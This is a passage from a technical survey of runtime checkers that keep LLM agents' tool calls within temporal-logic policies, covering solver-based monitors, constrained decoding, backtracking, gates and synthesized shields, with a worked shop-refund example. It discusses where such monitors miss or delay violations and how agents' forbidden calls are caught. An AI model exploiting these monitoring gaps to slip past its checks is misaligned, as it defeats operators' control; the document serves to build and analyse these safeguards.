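In Trace A, Rule 2 is currently satisfied until the refund, currently violated between the refund and the log entry, and currently satisfied again afterward. It never becomes permanently satisfied, because the agent could always issue another refund without logging it. A rule such as "identify some customer during the run" becomes permanently satisfied at the first successful lookup. The strict test that Kamath and colleagues rejected amounts to allowing a call only when the verdict is "permanently satisfied".

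Once a monitor reaches either of the two permanent verdicts on a rule, that verdict never changes. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* points out that the monitor can then stop analysing the rule. For a live agent, the monitor can therefore drop a permanently satisfied rule from all later queries.

Rule 1 can never be currently violated, because violations of a safety rule are final. Winkler and colleagues use this fact to skip a satisfiability check. If a safety rule fails on the trace so far, they can label it permanently violated without searching for a continuation that repairs it. For a specification made up only of safety rules, evaluating the rules on the recorded events gives the same answer as looking ahead, so looking ahead is worthwhile only when the specification includes obligations.

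Xiao and colleagues use the same four verdicts in ContrAgent. It blocks a proposed call only for a permanent violation and lets the run continue when an obligation is pending. At the end of the session, ContrAgent sends the agent a message for each obligation still pending, asking it to perform the missing action.

### Conflicts between rules that appear only after certain calls

Agent-C puts all the rules into one query, and this can reveal a violation that no single rule shows. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool named `close_books`, and adds Rule 3, which forbids log entries after the books are closed:

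```
Rule 3:  not Seq(close_books(), True, log_refund(id=.*), True)
```

The agent closes the books and then proposes `refund(51, card)`. Rule 2 alone allows this, because a log entry could still follow. Rule 3 alone also allows it, because the agent has not logged anything after closing. But the run cannot satisfy both rules after the refund, because Rule 2 requires a later log entry and Rule 3 forbids one. The joint query is therefore UNSAT, and Agent-C blocks the refund before the money is sent.

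VIGIL and ContrAgent check each rule separately, so they can easily report which one failed. In this case, both would let the refund through and detect the problem when the agent tried to log it or end the session. Xiao and colleagues test a whole library of rules for conflicts in advance by checking whether all the rules can hold together. The shop's rules would pass that test, because an agent that logs its refunds before closing the books satisfies all three. The conflict occurs only in traces where the agent closes the books first.

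Writing the rules as one formula does not guarantee that a monitor will detect a conflict between them as soon as it arises. ContrAgent uses progression, which rewrites a formula after each event into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. After a refund of order 51, for example, Rule 2 becomes "eventually log order 51, and keep following Rule 2". ContrAgent reports a permanent violation when the rewritten formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues note that such a report is always correct but can come late. If Rules 2 and 3 were a single formula, closing the books and then refunding order 51 would leave "eventually log order 51, and never log anything". No continuation can satisfy this, but neither half is false by itself, so simple rewriting would not reduce the formula to "false".

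Winkler and colleagues' algorithm rewrites the formula twice after each event, once as if the trace had ended and once as if it continued. The first version shows whether the rule holds now. If the rule does not hold, the algorithm checks whether the second version is satisfiable. If it is, the rule is currently violated but a continuation could still satisfy it. Otherwise, the violation is permanent. If the rule does hold, the algorithm checks whether the negation of the second version is satisfiable, which shows whether a continuation could still break the rule. The algorithm reports every permanent violation at the first step where it exists.

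Researchers call this anticipatory monitoring. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) gives an example in which the contradiction comes from data. A buyer agent receives a stream of ticket offers and must always keep the cheapest ticket for a certain concert bookmarked. The formula also requires that the agent end up with ticket `t123`, which costs 100 euros. Once the agent bookmarks a cheaper ticket, it can never go back to `t123` without breaking the first requirement. An anticipatory monitor reports the violation at that moment, while a monitor that reads only the trace so far can report it only when the run ends.

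### How far looking ahead can go

No algorithm can look ahead correctly for every rule that compares numbers at different steps, as *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) proves. For any formula p of this kind, the rule "next p" is violated if the run ends after one event, because there is no next step. The verdict after that event is therefore "currently violated" if some sequence of events satisfies p, and "permanently violated" otherwise. An algorithm that always found the right verdict could decide whether any such formula is satisfiable. That is impossible, because these formulas can describe the workings of a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose behavior no algorithm can predict in general.

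Quantifiers can also make checking undecidable. *On the feasibility of checking temporal integrity constraints*, which studies rules about how a database may change over time, shows that a single quantifier inside a temporal operator is enough. If every quantifier is a "for every" and stands outside the temporal operators, checking takes at most exponential time. Moving the quantifier to the front puts Rule 2 into this form: "for every order id, always, if a refund of id happens, then eventually a logging of id happens".

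Winkler and colleagues prove that their algorithm always terminates if the rules only compare rational numbers directly, using relations such as "equal" and "less than". This covers the rule "no refund may be larger than the previous one", but not "all refunds together must stay under 500 euros", because the running total at each step is the sum of two other numbers. The algorithm often finishes on such rules anyway. On 36 arithmetic problems collected from earlier work, it processed the whole trace within three minutes in 32 cases. Gianola and colleagues extend the termination guarantee to rules that combine direct comparisons with lookups in a read-only database, under some restrictions on the database's structure.

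A developer can also avoid the issue by keeping the running total outside the logic. In ContrAgent, ordinary code updates a counter at each call, and the rule compares the counter's current value with the limit. The temporal part of the rule then contains only true-or-false conditions, which are decidable. However, the monitor cannot analyze future totals.

### Three ways to encode the unfinished trace

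The formula "trace and specification" does not determine which time steps exist. Agent-C, bounded model checking and VIGIL each define them differently, and each produces a different kind of error.

In Agent-C, the quantifiers range over all natural numbers. A continuation can be as long as needed, so there is always a later step at which a pending obligation could be met. But the solver has to reason about infinitely many steps and may return "unknown".

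The shop's two alternating rules about messages and log entries show how this can happen. After the first message, the right answer is UNSAT. SMT solvers usually refute quantified formulas by substituting particular values. Here, the message at step 0 requires a log entry at some later step, which requires another message, and so on. All these steps must come before End, but End can be arbitrarily late, so any finite number of them fits without contradiction, and the solver could go on making substitutions forever. A proof would need induction, or the observation that a finite run has a last event. Agent-C accepts a call only if the answer is SAT, so an "unknown" blocks the call. That is correct here, but an "unknown" would also block a harmless call.

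The second encoding fixes a maximum number of steps h in advance, so the quantifiers can be written out as finite lists, as they are in VIGIL. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) use this encoding with h = 16 in *MANTRA*, a system that generates tests for agents. In one of their examples, the agent must check the warehouse inventory before assigning a worker to fetch the item. The formula lists every pair of positions i < j below h and requires that, for at least one pair, the inventory check is at i and the assignment is at j. They chose 16 because most of their tasks need only a few steps and because solving time rises sharply with the bound, especially when the answer is UNSAT.

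In a live checker, this encoding can reject a permitted call. Let h = 5, which allows steps 0 to 4. The agent has identified Ana, opened order 51 and refunded it, and now proposes a refund of her order 52 at step 3:

```
0  find_user(ana@example.com)
1  get_order(51)
2  refund(51, card)
3  refund(52, card)      proposed
4  (free)
```

Rule 2 now requires two log entries, and only one step is left. The solver returns UNSAT, although a run with one more step would comply. With h = 6, it returns SAT.

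SAT is reliable, because a compliant continuation that fits within the bound is a real continuation, but UNSAT may only mean that the bound was too low. MANTRA uses the solver to search for a trace on which two descriptions of the same procedure disagree. There, a low bound leads to a missed disagreement instead of a false alarm, because the solver can't find a disagreement that needs more steps, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. In the shop, the bound is high enough if it counts from the current step and leaves room for one log entry per unlogged refund. For an arbitrary specification, it can be hard to say how many extra steps are enough.

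VIGIL uses the third encoding, in which the only steps are the recorded events and the pending call. Li and colleagues treat this record as a closed world, assuming that anything missing from it did not happen. If the record contains no network call, a ban on network access holds. The check depends on a complete record, since a validation hidden inside a script would count as absent.

Like Agent-C, VIGIL joins the facts about the trace with a rule and checks whether the result is satisfiable. But VIGIL's query has no future events for the solver to fill in. The facts fix every value in the formula, so the solver only has to evaluate it, and the query is always decidable. UNSAT therefore means that the trace so far breaks the rule, not that every continuation does.

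The two meanings coincide for prohibitions and preconditions because these are safety rules, but they differ for obligations. Right after the refund of order 51, the list of later events is empty, so "some later event logs order 51" is false and the query is UNSAT. If VIGIL acted on this result, it would block every refund. It therefore checks prohibitions and preconditions before each call, and checks open obligations only when the run ends.

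| Encoding | Steps in the formula | `refund(51, card)` in Trace A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers over unbounded time (Agent-C) | All natural numbers | SAT | The solver may answer "unknown". |
| Unrolling to h steps | 0 to h − 1 | SAT if a step is left for the log entry | UNSAT may only reflect the bound. |
| Recorded events only (VIGIL) | The trace so far and the pending call | UNSAT for Rule 2, so the rule waits until the end | It cannot foresee that an obligation has become impossible. |

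If a specification contains only safety rules, the third encoding is the obvious choice, because it gives the same verdicts as the first but needs no quantifiers. If obligations and prohibitions can conflict, as they do when the shop closes its books, only an encoding with future steps detects the conflict in time. A SAT result still shows only that a compliant continuation is logically possible, and the agent's tools may not be able to produce it.

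### Finding the offending call

After an UNSAT answer, an operator can use the unsatisfiable core to find the call at fault if the software labels its conditions. *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) explains that a program can attach a label to each condition it asserts in Z3, and the core is then a list of labels.

VIGIL splits each rule into one condition per event, so a label in the core leads directly to a call. In the dashcam example, the fifth event, e5, uses the unvalidated motion estimate M to warp the previous video frame. The rule's condition for e5 is:

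```
if e5 is a successful warp, then
    some event e before e5 is a validation
    and target(e) = transform(e5)
```

The condition for e5 is false and the conditions for all other events are true. The core therefore contains only the condition for e5, and VIGIL reports e5 as the call to block.

The core identifies different events for different forms of rule. For a precondition, it identifies the call that came too early, and for a prohibition, it identifies the forbidden call. For an "until" rule such as "after a dispute opens, no refund until it closes", it identifies the event that opened the dispute, so the operator still has to look for the refund.

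Li and colleagues specify a minimal core, one from which no condition can be removed without losing the contradiction. Solvers don't necessarily return one. *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* (Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, 2017) reported that no publicly available SMT solver guaranteed a minimal core at the time, and that Z3 did not try to shrink the cores it found. If a core is too large, calls could be blamed for a contradiction they didn't contribute to. A program can shrink the core by removing one label at a time and checking whether the rest is still UNSAT.

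A minimal core can also omit violations. Suppose a finished run contains two warps, each using a different estimate that nobody validated. Either failed condition contradicts the facts by itself, so a minimal core contains only one of them. To list every violation, an auditor has to remove each condition the solver reports and query it again until the answer is SAT. This rarely matters for preconditions during a live run, because the checker has already approved the earlier calls and only the pending one can be at fault.

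Obligations are different because the event in the core has already happened. If the shop's agent stops without logging its refund, the core points to `refund(51, card)`, which the checker can no longer block. The label can still help the agent repair the run because it contains the number of the order whose refund was not logged.

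## Calling the solver while the model writes a tool call

An UNSAT result stops a call from running, so the agent has to do something else. Its options depend on where the check takes place. Software that controls the model's text generation can delete the rejected call and let the model continue from just before it, but software that only receives finished responses has to request a new one or send back an error message.

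### Masking tokens

At each step of generation, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and samples the next token. Constrained decoding masks forbidden tokens before the scores become probabilities. *XGrammar* (2024) describes masking as setting these tokens' scores to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

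A grammar usually determines which tokens are forbidden. Agent-C's grammar describes a tool call in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

```
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"id": 51}}
```

After `"name":` the grammar allows only a string, so the mask excludes a token such as `}`. The general rule, given in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), is to exclude a token if no completion of the resulting text could satisfy the constraint. Applying this rule is complicated because one of the model's tokens may cover several grammar symbols or only part of one.

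A mask guarantees that the text can still be completed, but *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that generation can reach its token limit in the middle of a legal output. To prevent this, the mask can also exclude any token after which the output can't be finished within the remaining budget.

Agent-C's grammar can require an id to be present, but it cannot require that order 51 belong to the customer the agent identified. Masking tokens according to Rule 1 would take a solver query before every token. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025) presents NetNomos, which works this way, using an SMT solver to compute the valid next tokens at each step. This would be awkward for tool calls because the state functions need complete arguments. Once the model has written `5`, the id could still be 5, 51 or 519, so the checker would have to look up the owner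 of every order whose number starts with 5.

Masking is easier if the software can list the forbidden calls in advance. *MENTOR* (2026) describes an evaluator that follows the run and determines which calls are unsafe at the current stage. Its "token shield" converts tool names and argument values into token sequences and changes token probabilities only inside tool calls.

### Backtracking to a grammar symbol

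Instead of preventing a bad token, the software can let the model write a meaningful unit, check it and delete it if necessary. Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues (2024), in *IterGen*, built a library for this. The developer supplies a grammar and writes a program with three functions:

- `forward(symbol)` generates text until the model has completed one more occurrence of the symbol.
- `view(symbol)` returns the parts of the text that match the symbol.
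- `backward(symbol)` deletes the last occurrence of the symbol and everything after it.

One of their programs generates SQL queries. It calls `forward` to generate up to the next table or column name, looks the name up in the database's schema, and calls `backward` if the name doesn't exist. On the 1,034 questions of the Spider dataset, an average of 41.6% of the queries returned the right result across several small models, compared with 35.2% for a tool that enforced only the grammar.

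`backward` requires the starting position of each symbol, so IterGen runs a parser alongside the model and records the start and end of every symbol it recognizes. Often the parser can't detect the end of a symbol until it processes the next token, so the model generates one extra token, which IterGen then removes. IterGen also keeps the model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. After a deletion, the cache still covers the remaining text, so the model does not have to process the prompt again.

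If IterGen only deleted the text, the model would write the same name again at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable token. IterGen therefore multiplies the probability of a discarded token by (1 − γ)^α, where α is the number of times the token has been discarded and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Ugare and colleagues set γ to 0.7 for the SQL test.

### Agent-C's procedure for open-weight models

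Agent-C uses the same kind of backtracking with open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so a developer can run them on their own hardware and read every token probability. Suppose that a customer of the shop writes, "What is in order 51? My email address is ana@example.com." Kamath and colleagues generate the agent's next call as follows:

1. The model writes a tool name, here `get_order`.
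2. The model writes one argument, here `"id": 51`, and Agent-C checks its type. If the tool expects a number and the model wrote `"fifty-one"`, Agent-C deletes only that argument and samples it again.
3. Step 2 repeats until the call has all the arguments that the tool requires.
4. Agent-C runs the state functions for this tool. Here, they return `ana` as the owner of order 51.
5. Agent-C appends the call to the trace and asks the solver whether the trace and the specification can both be true.
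6. If the answer is SAT, the call goes to the tool. After any other answer, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool name and returns to step 1.

In this case, the solver returns UNSAT because no lookup came before the call. On the next attempt, the model might write `find_user(ana@example.com)`, which passes.

In the published algorithm, the solver runs once per completed call, not once per token, so a thirty-token call needs one solver query. Kamath and colleagues write that Agent-C detects violations during token generation and can check even part of a call, but the algorithm applies only the type check in step 2 to an unfinished call.

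The solver can sometimes detect a violation from the tool name alone. At the start of a run, `get_order` contradicts Rule 1 whatever id follows, because there are no earlier steps. Querying after the name would avoid generating the arguments for such a call, but it would double the number of queries for each call that passes. It also wouldn't catch an agent that identifies Ben and then opens Ana's order, because that violation depends on the id.

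### When the attempts run out

Two limits keep the procedure from running forever. The first caps how many arguments the model can write in one attempt at a call. Correct arguments count too, so a tool with six arguments needs a limit of at least six. The second caps the number of attempts at the whole call.

When the second limit is reached, Agent-C calls a tool named `emit_error`. The tool takes one argument, a message listing possible reasons for the failure, and returns it. The call does not access the tools' data, and no rule refers to it, so it cannot violate the specification. The message enters the prompt like any other tool output, and the model then starts a new round.

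This message gives the model an explanation, which backtracking alone does not. Without it, the model may also be unable to abandon the tool call. By IterGen's definition, deleting the last tool name keeps the text before it, including the opening of the call. The next attempt must therefore also be a tool call, even if the model should be asking the customer for an email address.

In one of Kamath and colleagues' case studies, a τ-bench task, a customer named Aarav Anderson wanted to exchange two tea kettles. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, first tried to open the order without identifying him, and Agent-C rejected the call. In the next round, the model looked him up by name and zip code, then completed the task without a violation.

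The pseudocode lets the model retry a rejected call but not a rejected ending. If the solver rejects the ending because a refund is still unlogged, the model gets no chance to add the log entry. The pseudocode also has no separate case for a question to the customer. If it were implemented exactly as written, an agent that refunds order 51 and asks "Is there anything else?" before logging the refund would end its run in an error. A developer with obligations like Rule 2 would probably want to return the reason for the rejection to the model instead, as ContrAgent does at the end of a session.

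### Models behind an API

Backtracking requires access to the model's probabilities while it generates. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that its method could not be used with services such as OpenAI's because they did not provide the full distribution over the vocabulary. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues gave the same reason for writing a second version of their algorithm, which they used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

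In this version, the model writes its whole answer before Agent-C checks anything. Agent-C then extracts the call, checks the arguments, reads the state and queries the solver as before. If any check fails, whether because one argument has the wrong type or because the call is forbidden, Agent-C discards the answer and sends the entire prompt again.

The pseudocode sends the same prompt at every attempt. Kamath and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 at temperature 0, where the same prompt should usually produce the same call. The model would therefore probably repeat the rejected call until `emit_error` added a message to its prompt. Adding the reason for the rejection to the prompt after the first failure would be an easy improvement.

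### Backtracking against reprompting

Kamath and colleagues compared the two versions with Qwen3-8B on τ-bench's ordinary retail and airline tasks. Both versions had 100% conformance because they send the solver the same query. The table shows utility (the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule) and the average number of tokens per call to the model through Agent-C.

| | Retail, backtracking | Retail, reprompting | Airline, backtracking | Airline, reprompting |
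|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 42.11% | 36.52% | 39.27% | 36.73% |
| Input tokens | 4,156 | 5,437 | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| of which repeated prompts | 0 | 1,439 | 0 | 2,518 |
| Output tokens | 359 | 600 | 415 | 899 |
| of which rejected | 18 | 257 | 23 | 498 |

Compared with reprompting, backtracking reduced input tokens by 24% on retail tasks and 40% on airline tasks, and output tokens by 40% and 54%, respectively. Almost all of the difference in output came from rejected tokens, which made up more than half of the output on airline tasks with reprompting. Excluding rejected tokens, the model wrote about 341 tokens per invocation with backtracking and 343 with reprompting on retail tasks, and 392 and 401 on airline tasks.

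The difference in utility is harder to interpret. The gap of 2.5 percentage points on airline tasks is about one task, since the set has only 50, and the gap of 5.6 points on retail tasks is about six of 115. Only the first version enforces the grammar during generation and repairs single arguments, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these features from that of backtracking.

A model that rarely proposes a forbidden or malformed call would also gain less than Qwen3-8B did from retries that take little compute. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for program code. Constraints that matched the target language well helped a model with 2 billion parameters more than one with 32 billion.

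### A gate between generation and execution

A third option is to let the model finish its answer and check each call just before the tool runs. VIGIL works this way, and Elkoussy and Perez offer it as one use of AgentLTL. Like reprompting, this gate checks the call after generation, but it leaves the rejected call in the conversation and returns an explanation in place of the tool's output, such as "Identify the owner of order 51 first." The model can then respond with another call or a question to the customer. The "prompt shield" in *MENTOR* is such a gate, and it returns the verdict and advice as text along with the outcome of the call.

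A gate has to handle answers that contain several calls. *SchemaFill* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes an ordered list of calls and the software sends them to the tools only after the list is complete. Suppose the list is `find_user(ben@example.com)`, `get_order(51)`. If the gate checks both calls before running either, `find_user` has no output yet. The solver can set that output to `ana` and return SAT, and the agent then opens Ana's order after identifying Ben. The gate therefore has to check and run the calls one at a time, so that the solver has the real output of the first call when it checks the second.

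The placements compare as follows:

| Placement | What happens to a forbidden call | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token mask | The model cannot write it. | Control over token probabilities |
| Backtracking | The software deletes it and generation resumes at the tool name. | Control over token probabilities and, to save time, the model's cache |
| Reprompting | The software discards the answer and sends the prompt again. | An ordinary API |
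| Gate | The model receives an error message as the tool's output. | An ordinary API |

In all four cases, the developer must also control the software that runs the tools. If the provider runs a tool on its own servers, such as a built-in web search, the call may finish before the developer's checker receives it.

For a model behind an API, a gate that returns error messages describing what went wrong seems the better default. It needs no more access than reprompting and avoids sending an unchanged prompt several times. For an open-weight model, backtracking saves tokens, and the developer can still add a gate after it.

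*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that a mask meant to enforce the format of an agent's final answer can prevent tool calls altogether, because it excludes the tokens that begin a call. The model then produces well-formed answers with no sign that anything is missing. A checker for Rule 1 would not detect the problem either, since a run without calls satisfies the rule vacuously.

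### What rejection does to the model's choices

Blocking some outputs changes the probabilities of the others. The ideal change would keep the permitted outputs in their original proportions. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, write this target as

> P(w given the constraint) = P(w) / (sum of P over all permitted outputs)

where P(w) is the probability that the unconstrained model writes w. If a model gives a forbidden call 80%, one permitted call 16% and another 4%, the permitted calls should end up with 80% and 20%.

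Masking misses this target because it is applied one token at a time. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the error with strings of five binary digits. Suppose that all strings are equally likely, and that a string starting with 0 may continue only with 0. The 17 permitted strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17. But a mask allows both digits at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time. Every later digit must then be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2.

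*AdapTrack* (Li, Li et al., 2025) shows the same effect in a realistic case. A programmer wants the rank of a matrix in a version of the PyTorch library where the function `matrix_rank` has moved to `linalg.matrix_rank`. The model assigns a probability of 57.44% to the old name, 19.21% to the new name and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a different function. The mask cannot exclude the first token, `matrix`, because `matrix_power` also starts with it. After the model writes `matrix_`, the mask blocks `rank` and the most likely token left is `power`, so the probability of `matrix_power` rises from 0.20% to 57.70%.

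A mask on tool arguments could cause the same problem for the shop. Suppose the shop allows refunds only to the original card, and the model has written `refund(51,` and is about to add `paypal`. A mask would push it to write `card` instead. That call is allowed, but the customer may not have wanted a refund to the card. Deleting the call back to the tool name lets the model reconsider whether to issue a refund.

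*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) gives the exact correction for masking, which is to weight each token by the probability that the model would then complete a valid output. In the binary example, that weight is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, which gives 1/17 again. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls this computation generally impractical for a real model because it requires the total probability of all valid continuations.

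Rejection sampling, which samples whole outputs and discards the forbidden ones, samples exactly from the target distribution because it preserves the relative odds of permitted outputs. But it can take a long time, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that nothing bounds the number of attempts. If 1% of the model's probability is on permitted calls, rejection sampling needs 100 attempts on average, and a limit of five attempts fails about 95% of the time.

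Agent-C's backtracking resembles rejection sampling, but it doesn't preserve the relative probabilities of the allowed outputs. The Qwen3 experiments used a temperature of 0, so they involved no sampling. Kamath and colleagues also apply penalties to avoid repeating a violation. Ugare and colleagues acknowledge that IterGen's penalty can skew the distribution by pushing a new attempt away from the old one at its first token.

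The penalty for a forbidden call can also fall on a permitted one that starts with the same token. Suppose each tool name is one token, and the model gives 75% to `refund(51, paypal)`, which is forbidden, and 15% to `refund(51, card)` and 10% to `get_order(51)`, which are both permitted. The token `refund` starts with 90%. With γ = 0.7, one rejection lowers its weight to 27%, which still exceeds the 10% for `get_order`, so the model tries PayPal again. A second rejection lowers the weight to 8.1%, and the model switches to `get_order(51)`, although the refund to the card was more probable.

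Two methods avoid this. When AdapTrack finds a forbidden continuation, it recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens and uses them to decide at random whether to go back and change those tokens. In the PyTorch example, this lowers the probability of `matrix` from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the method nearly always goes back. On a set of programming tasks built from real code, its accuracy was up to 39% higher, in relative terms, than masking's.

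CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, stores every forbidden prefix it finds and subtracts that prefix's probability from later draws. It never repeats a known mistake, and the permitted outputs keep their exact proportions. The method helps more as more samples are drawn from the same prompt, as in generating test files for a database program. An agent would benefit less because it usually needs only one call before its prompt changes.

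This affects whether a permitted call is sensible, but not whether a call is permitted, since the solver checks whatever the model writes. For agents, a gate avoids the problem differently, by changing the prompt and leaving the probabilities alone. The next call then comes from the model's own distribution, given that the previous call was rejected.

### Checks during the reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and a mistake in it can lead to a forbidden call much later. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) moves some of the checking to the reasoning stage. At regular intervals, it starts a second copy of the generation from the text so far and prompts it to list the facts that a checker needs, such as the next move in a maze puzzle. Programs then check these facts while the main generation continues. The programs can be ordinary code or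 use Z3 or the proof language Lean.

The main model keeps writing during a check, so checks hardly delay a run without violations, except that interwhen holds calls that change data until the check is finished. If a check fails, interwhen deletes everything the main model wrote after the copy was made, adds feedback and resumes from there. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution".

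Bhat and colleagues tested the system on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with a Qwen3 model of 30 billion parameters. When the agent had all the customer's information from the start, checks derived from the written policy raised the average score from 32.2% to 42.1%. The score reached 71.1% when they added rules based on failures in earlier runs, and 87.7% when a small model also listed the tool calls that each task should contain. These last two additions help by telling the agent more about how to do the task, so the rise to 42.1% is the fairest estimate of what enforcing the written policy contributed. The version with only the policy checks used 17% more tokens than the unchecked model.

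Extracting facts from free text is the weak point. Tool calls have a fixed format, and Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in 14,600 of them. In the maze puzzles, where the model had to find the moves in its own reasoning, 0.04% of the extracted states were wrong. Their mathematical analysis shows that missed violations are less harmful than false alarms. If a checker never flags a correct step, and its feedback repairs errors at least as often as the model would by itself, checking cannot reduce the probability that a run complies. A false alarm can lead the model to abandon a correct step. For rules about the order of tool calls, the recorded trace already contains the exact facts, so checks on the reasoning are most useful as an early warning, and the solver's check before each call still determines whether it runs.

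## What the check guarantees and what it assumes

When the solver returns SAT, Agent-C runs the proposed call. Kamath and colleagues prove two theorems about the resulting traces. Below, T is the trace so far, S is the specification, and T + c is T with the call c added. "T ⊢ S" means that T complies with S.

```
Per-call theorem:   If T ⊢ S and Agent-C returns the call c,
                    then T + c ⊢ S.

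Whole-run theorem:  If a run starts with an empty trace and ends
                    normally, then T ⊢ S for every trace T along
                    the way, including the last, which ends in End.
```

For an unfinished run, compliance means only that the run can still be completed without breaking a rule. Right after the shop's agent refunds order 51, the trace complies with Rule 2 even though the log entry is missing. If the server crashes at that moment, the refund stays unlogged, and both theorems still hold. A trace that ends in End is complete, so its compliance means that the agent followed every rule.

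The check gives a stronger guarantee for safety rules such as Rule 1. No continuation can repair a violation of Rule 1, so a compliant trace contains no such violation, even if the run stops unexpectedly.

The whole-run theorem covers only runs that end normally. It does not apply if Agent-C ends the run with an error event, for example because a refund is still unlogged.

Neither theorem guarantees that the agent gets anything done, since a checker that rejected every call would satisfy both. Agent-C rejects every call if the rules contradict each other from the start, because then even the empty trace has no compliant continuation.

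### Why the theorems hold

Agent-C's algorithm returns a call in only two cases. Either the solver has just returned SAT for T + c, which is the definition of compliance, or the attempts have run out and Agent-C returns `emit_error`, a tool that no rule can mention. The error event takes up a time step, but Agent-C's rules depend only on the order of events, so a compliant continuation of T can still start one step later. If the rule language had a "next" operator or deadlines counted in calls, the extra event could cause a violation.

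For the whole-run theorem, Kamath and colleagues argue that no step of the agent loop makes a compliant trace noncompliant. Querying the model and returning outputs to it do not change the trace. Adding a call preserves compliance by the per-call theorem, and Agent-C adds a normal End only after the solver returns SAT. The remaining step, execution, adds the tool's output to the last event. They argue that rules may refer only to the outputs of earlier calls, so the new output cannot affect the verdict.

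This is correct if the specification contains only safety rules, because the run could stop right after the tool returned, whatever the output was, and make no later call that the output could rule out. But an obligation can require another call, and whether the rules allow that call can depend on the output.

### An obligation that the agent cannot meet

Suppose the shop adds a tool named `check_payout`, which asks the bank whether a refund has reached the customer. Rule 4 allows a log entry only after the bank has confirmed the payment:

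```
Rule 4:  Before(log_refund(id=a), True,
                c:check_payout(id=b),
                a == b && output(c) == "received")
```

The bank's service is broken and always returns "error". The agent has identified Ana and opened her order, and it now proposes these steps:

| Proposed step | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `refund(51, card)` | SAT | A later payout check could return "received". |
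| `check_payout(51)` | SAT | The output does not exist yet, so the solver can set it to "received". |
| `log_refund(51)` | UNSAT | The payout check returned "error". |
| `check_payout(51)` | SAT | The second check could return "received". |
| End the run | UNSAT | The refund has no log entry. |

The agent can repeat the payout check forever, and the solver will return SAT each time. These answers are logically correct because the rules allow a continuation in which the bank confirms the payment, and no constraint in the query rules it out. Once the agent gives up, the run ends in an error, and the shop has an unlogged refund.

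Now suppose the bank charges for each check, so Rule 5 allows only one per order:

```
Rule 5:  not Seq(check_payout(id=a), True,
                 check_payout(id=b), a == b)
```

The trace complies before the first payout check runs. After the check returns "error", no continuation can satisfy the rules, because Rule 2 requires a log entry, Rule 4 requires a successful check before that entry, and Rule 5 forbids another check. Running an approved call has therefore made the trace noncompliant, which the argument about the execution step was supposed to rule out. The error was a new output when it arrived, but it is an earlier output by the time the agent proposes `log_refund`.

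The whole-run theorem still holds, and it has a shorter proof. Before a run ends normally, the solver must return SAT for all the recorded events and outputs, followed by End. Nothing is left undetermined at that point, so SAT means that the finished run itself satisfies the rules. Each earlier trace therefore had at least one compliant continuation, the one that took place. However, a more general theorem in the appendix, which also covers runs still in progress, fails in this example.

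Every query contains the whole trace, so after the failed check the solver returns UNSAT for every later proposal, including a call that would hand the customer over to a human employee. A developer who uses obligations should detect this situation and alert someone instead of letting the agent keep proposing actions that will be rejected.

### Planning for every reply

Reactive synthesis, a method for constructing controllers from temporal rules, addresses this problem by treating the run as a game. The agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses the outputs. A specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that satisfies it however the environment replies. The quantifiers differ from those in Agent-C's query:

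```
Agent-C:    there is a call and there is an output, then
            there is a call and there is an output, ...
            such that S holds

Synthesis:  there is a call such that, for every output,
            there is a call such that, for every output, ...
            S holds
```

The refund of order 51 fails the second test. The environment can return "error" for every payout check, so the agent would have no way to log the refund. A shield, which is a checker synthesized from the rules in this way, would block the refund before any money moved. But it would also block refunds on days when the bank's service works, because the service could always fail.

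The shop could change the rules so that the agent can meet the obligation without the bank, for example by reporting a failed payout check to the accounting department. It could also add an assumption to the specification, such as "the bank confirms a payment by the third check". Refunds would then be possible, but the guarantee would not hold if the bank broke the assumption.

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) builds such a shield for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model translates instructions like "Trot slowly and turn left" into 17 bits that specify the gait, foot contacts, speed and posture. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings, including the terrain, slope and nearby obstacles. One rule limits the speed to level 3 of 15 on slippery ground, and another requires the robot to eventually slow down after moving fast.

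There are 131,072 possible actions and about a million possible sensor readings. Both numbers are finite, so an algorithm can always decide whether the rules are realizable, although the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the rules. Rodríguez and Sánchez compute the shield in advance, so at each step the software only looks up the current situation in a table and replaces the proposed action if it is unsafe. This took about 0.095 milliseconds per step.

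They tested four simulated robots in 120 scenarios each, with 1,000 steps per scenario. The table shows the total number of violations:

| Source of the instructions | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| LLM planner | 560 | 0 |
| LLM planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

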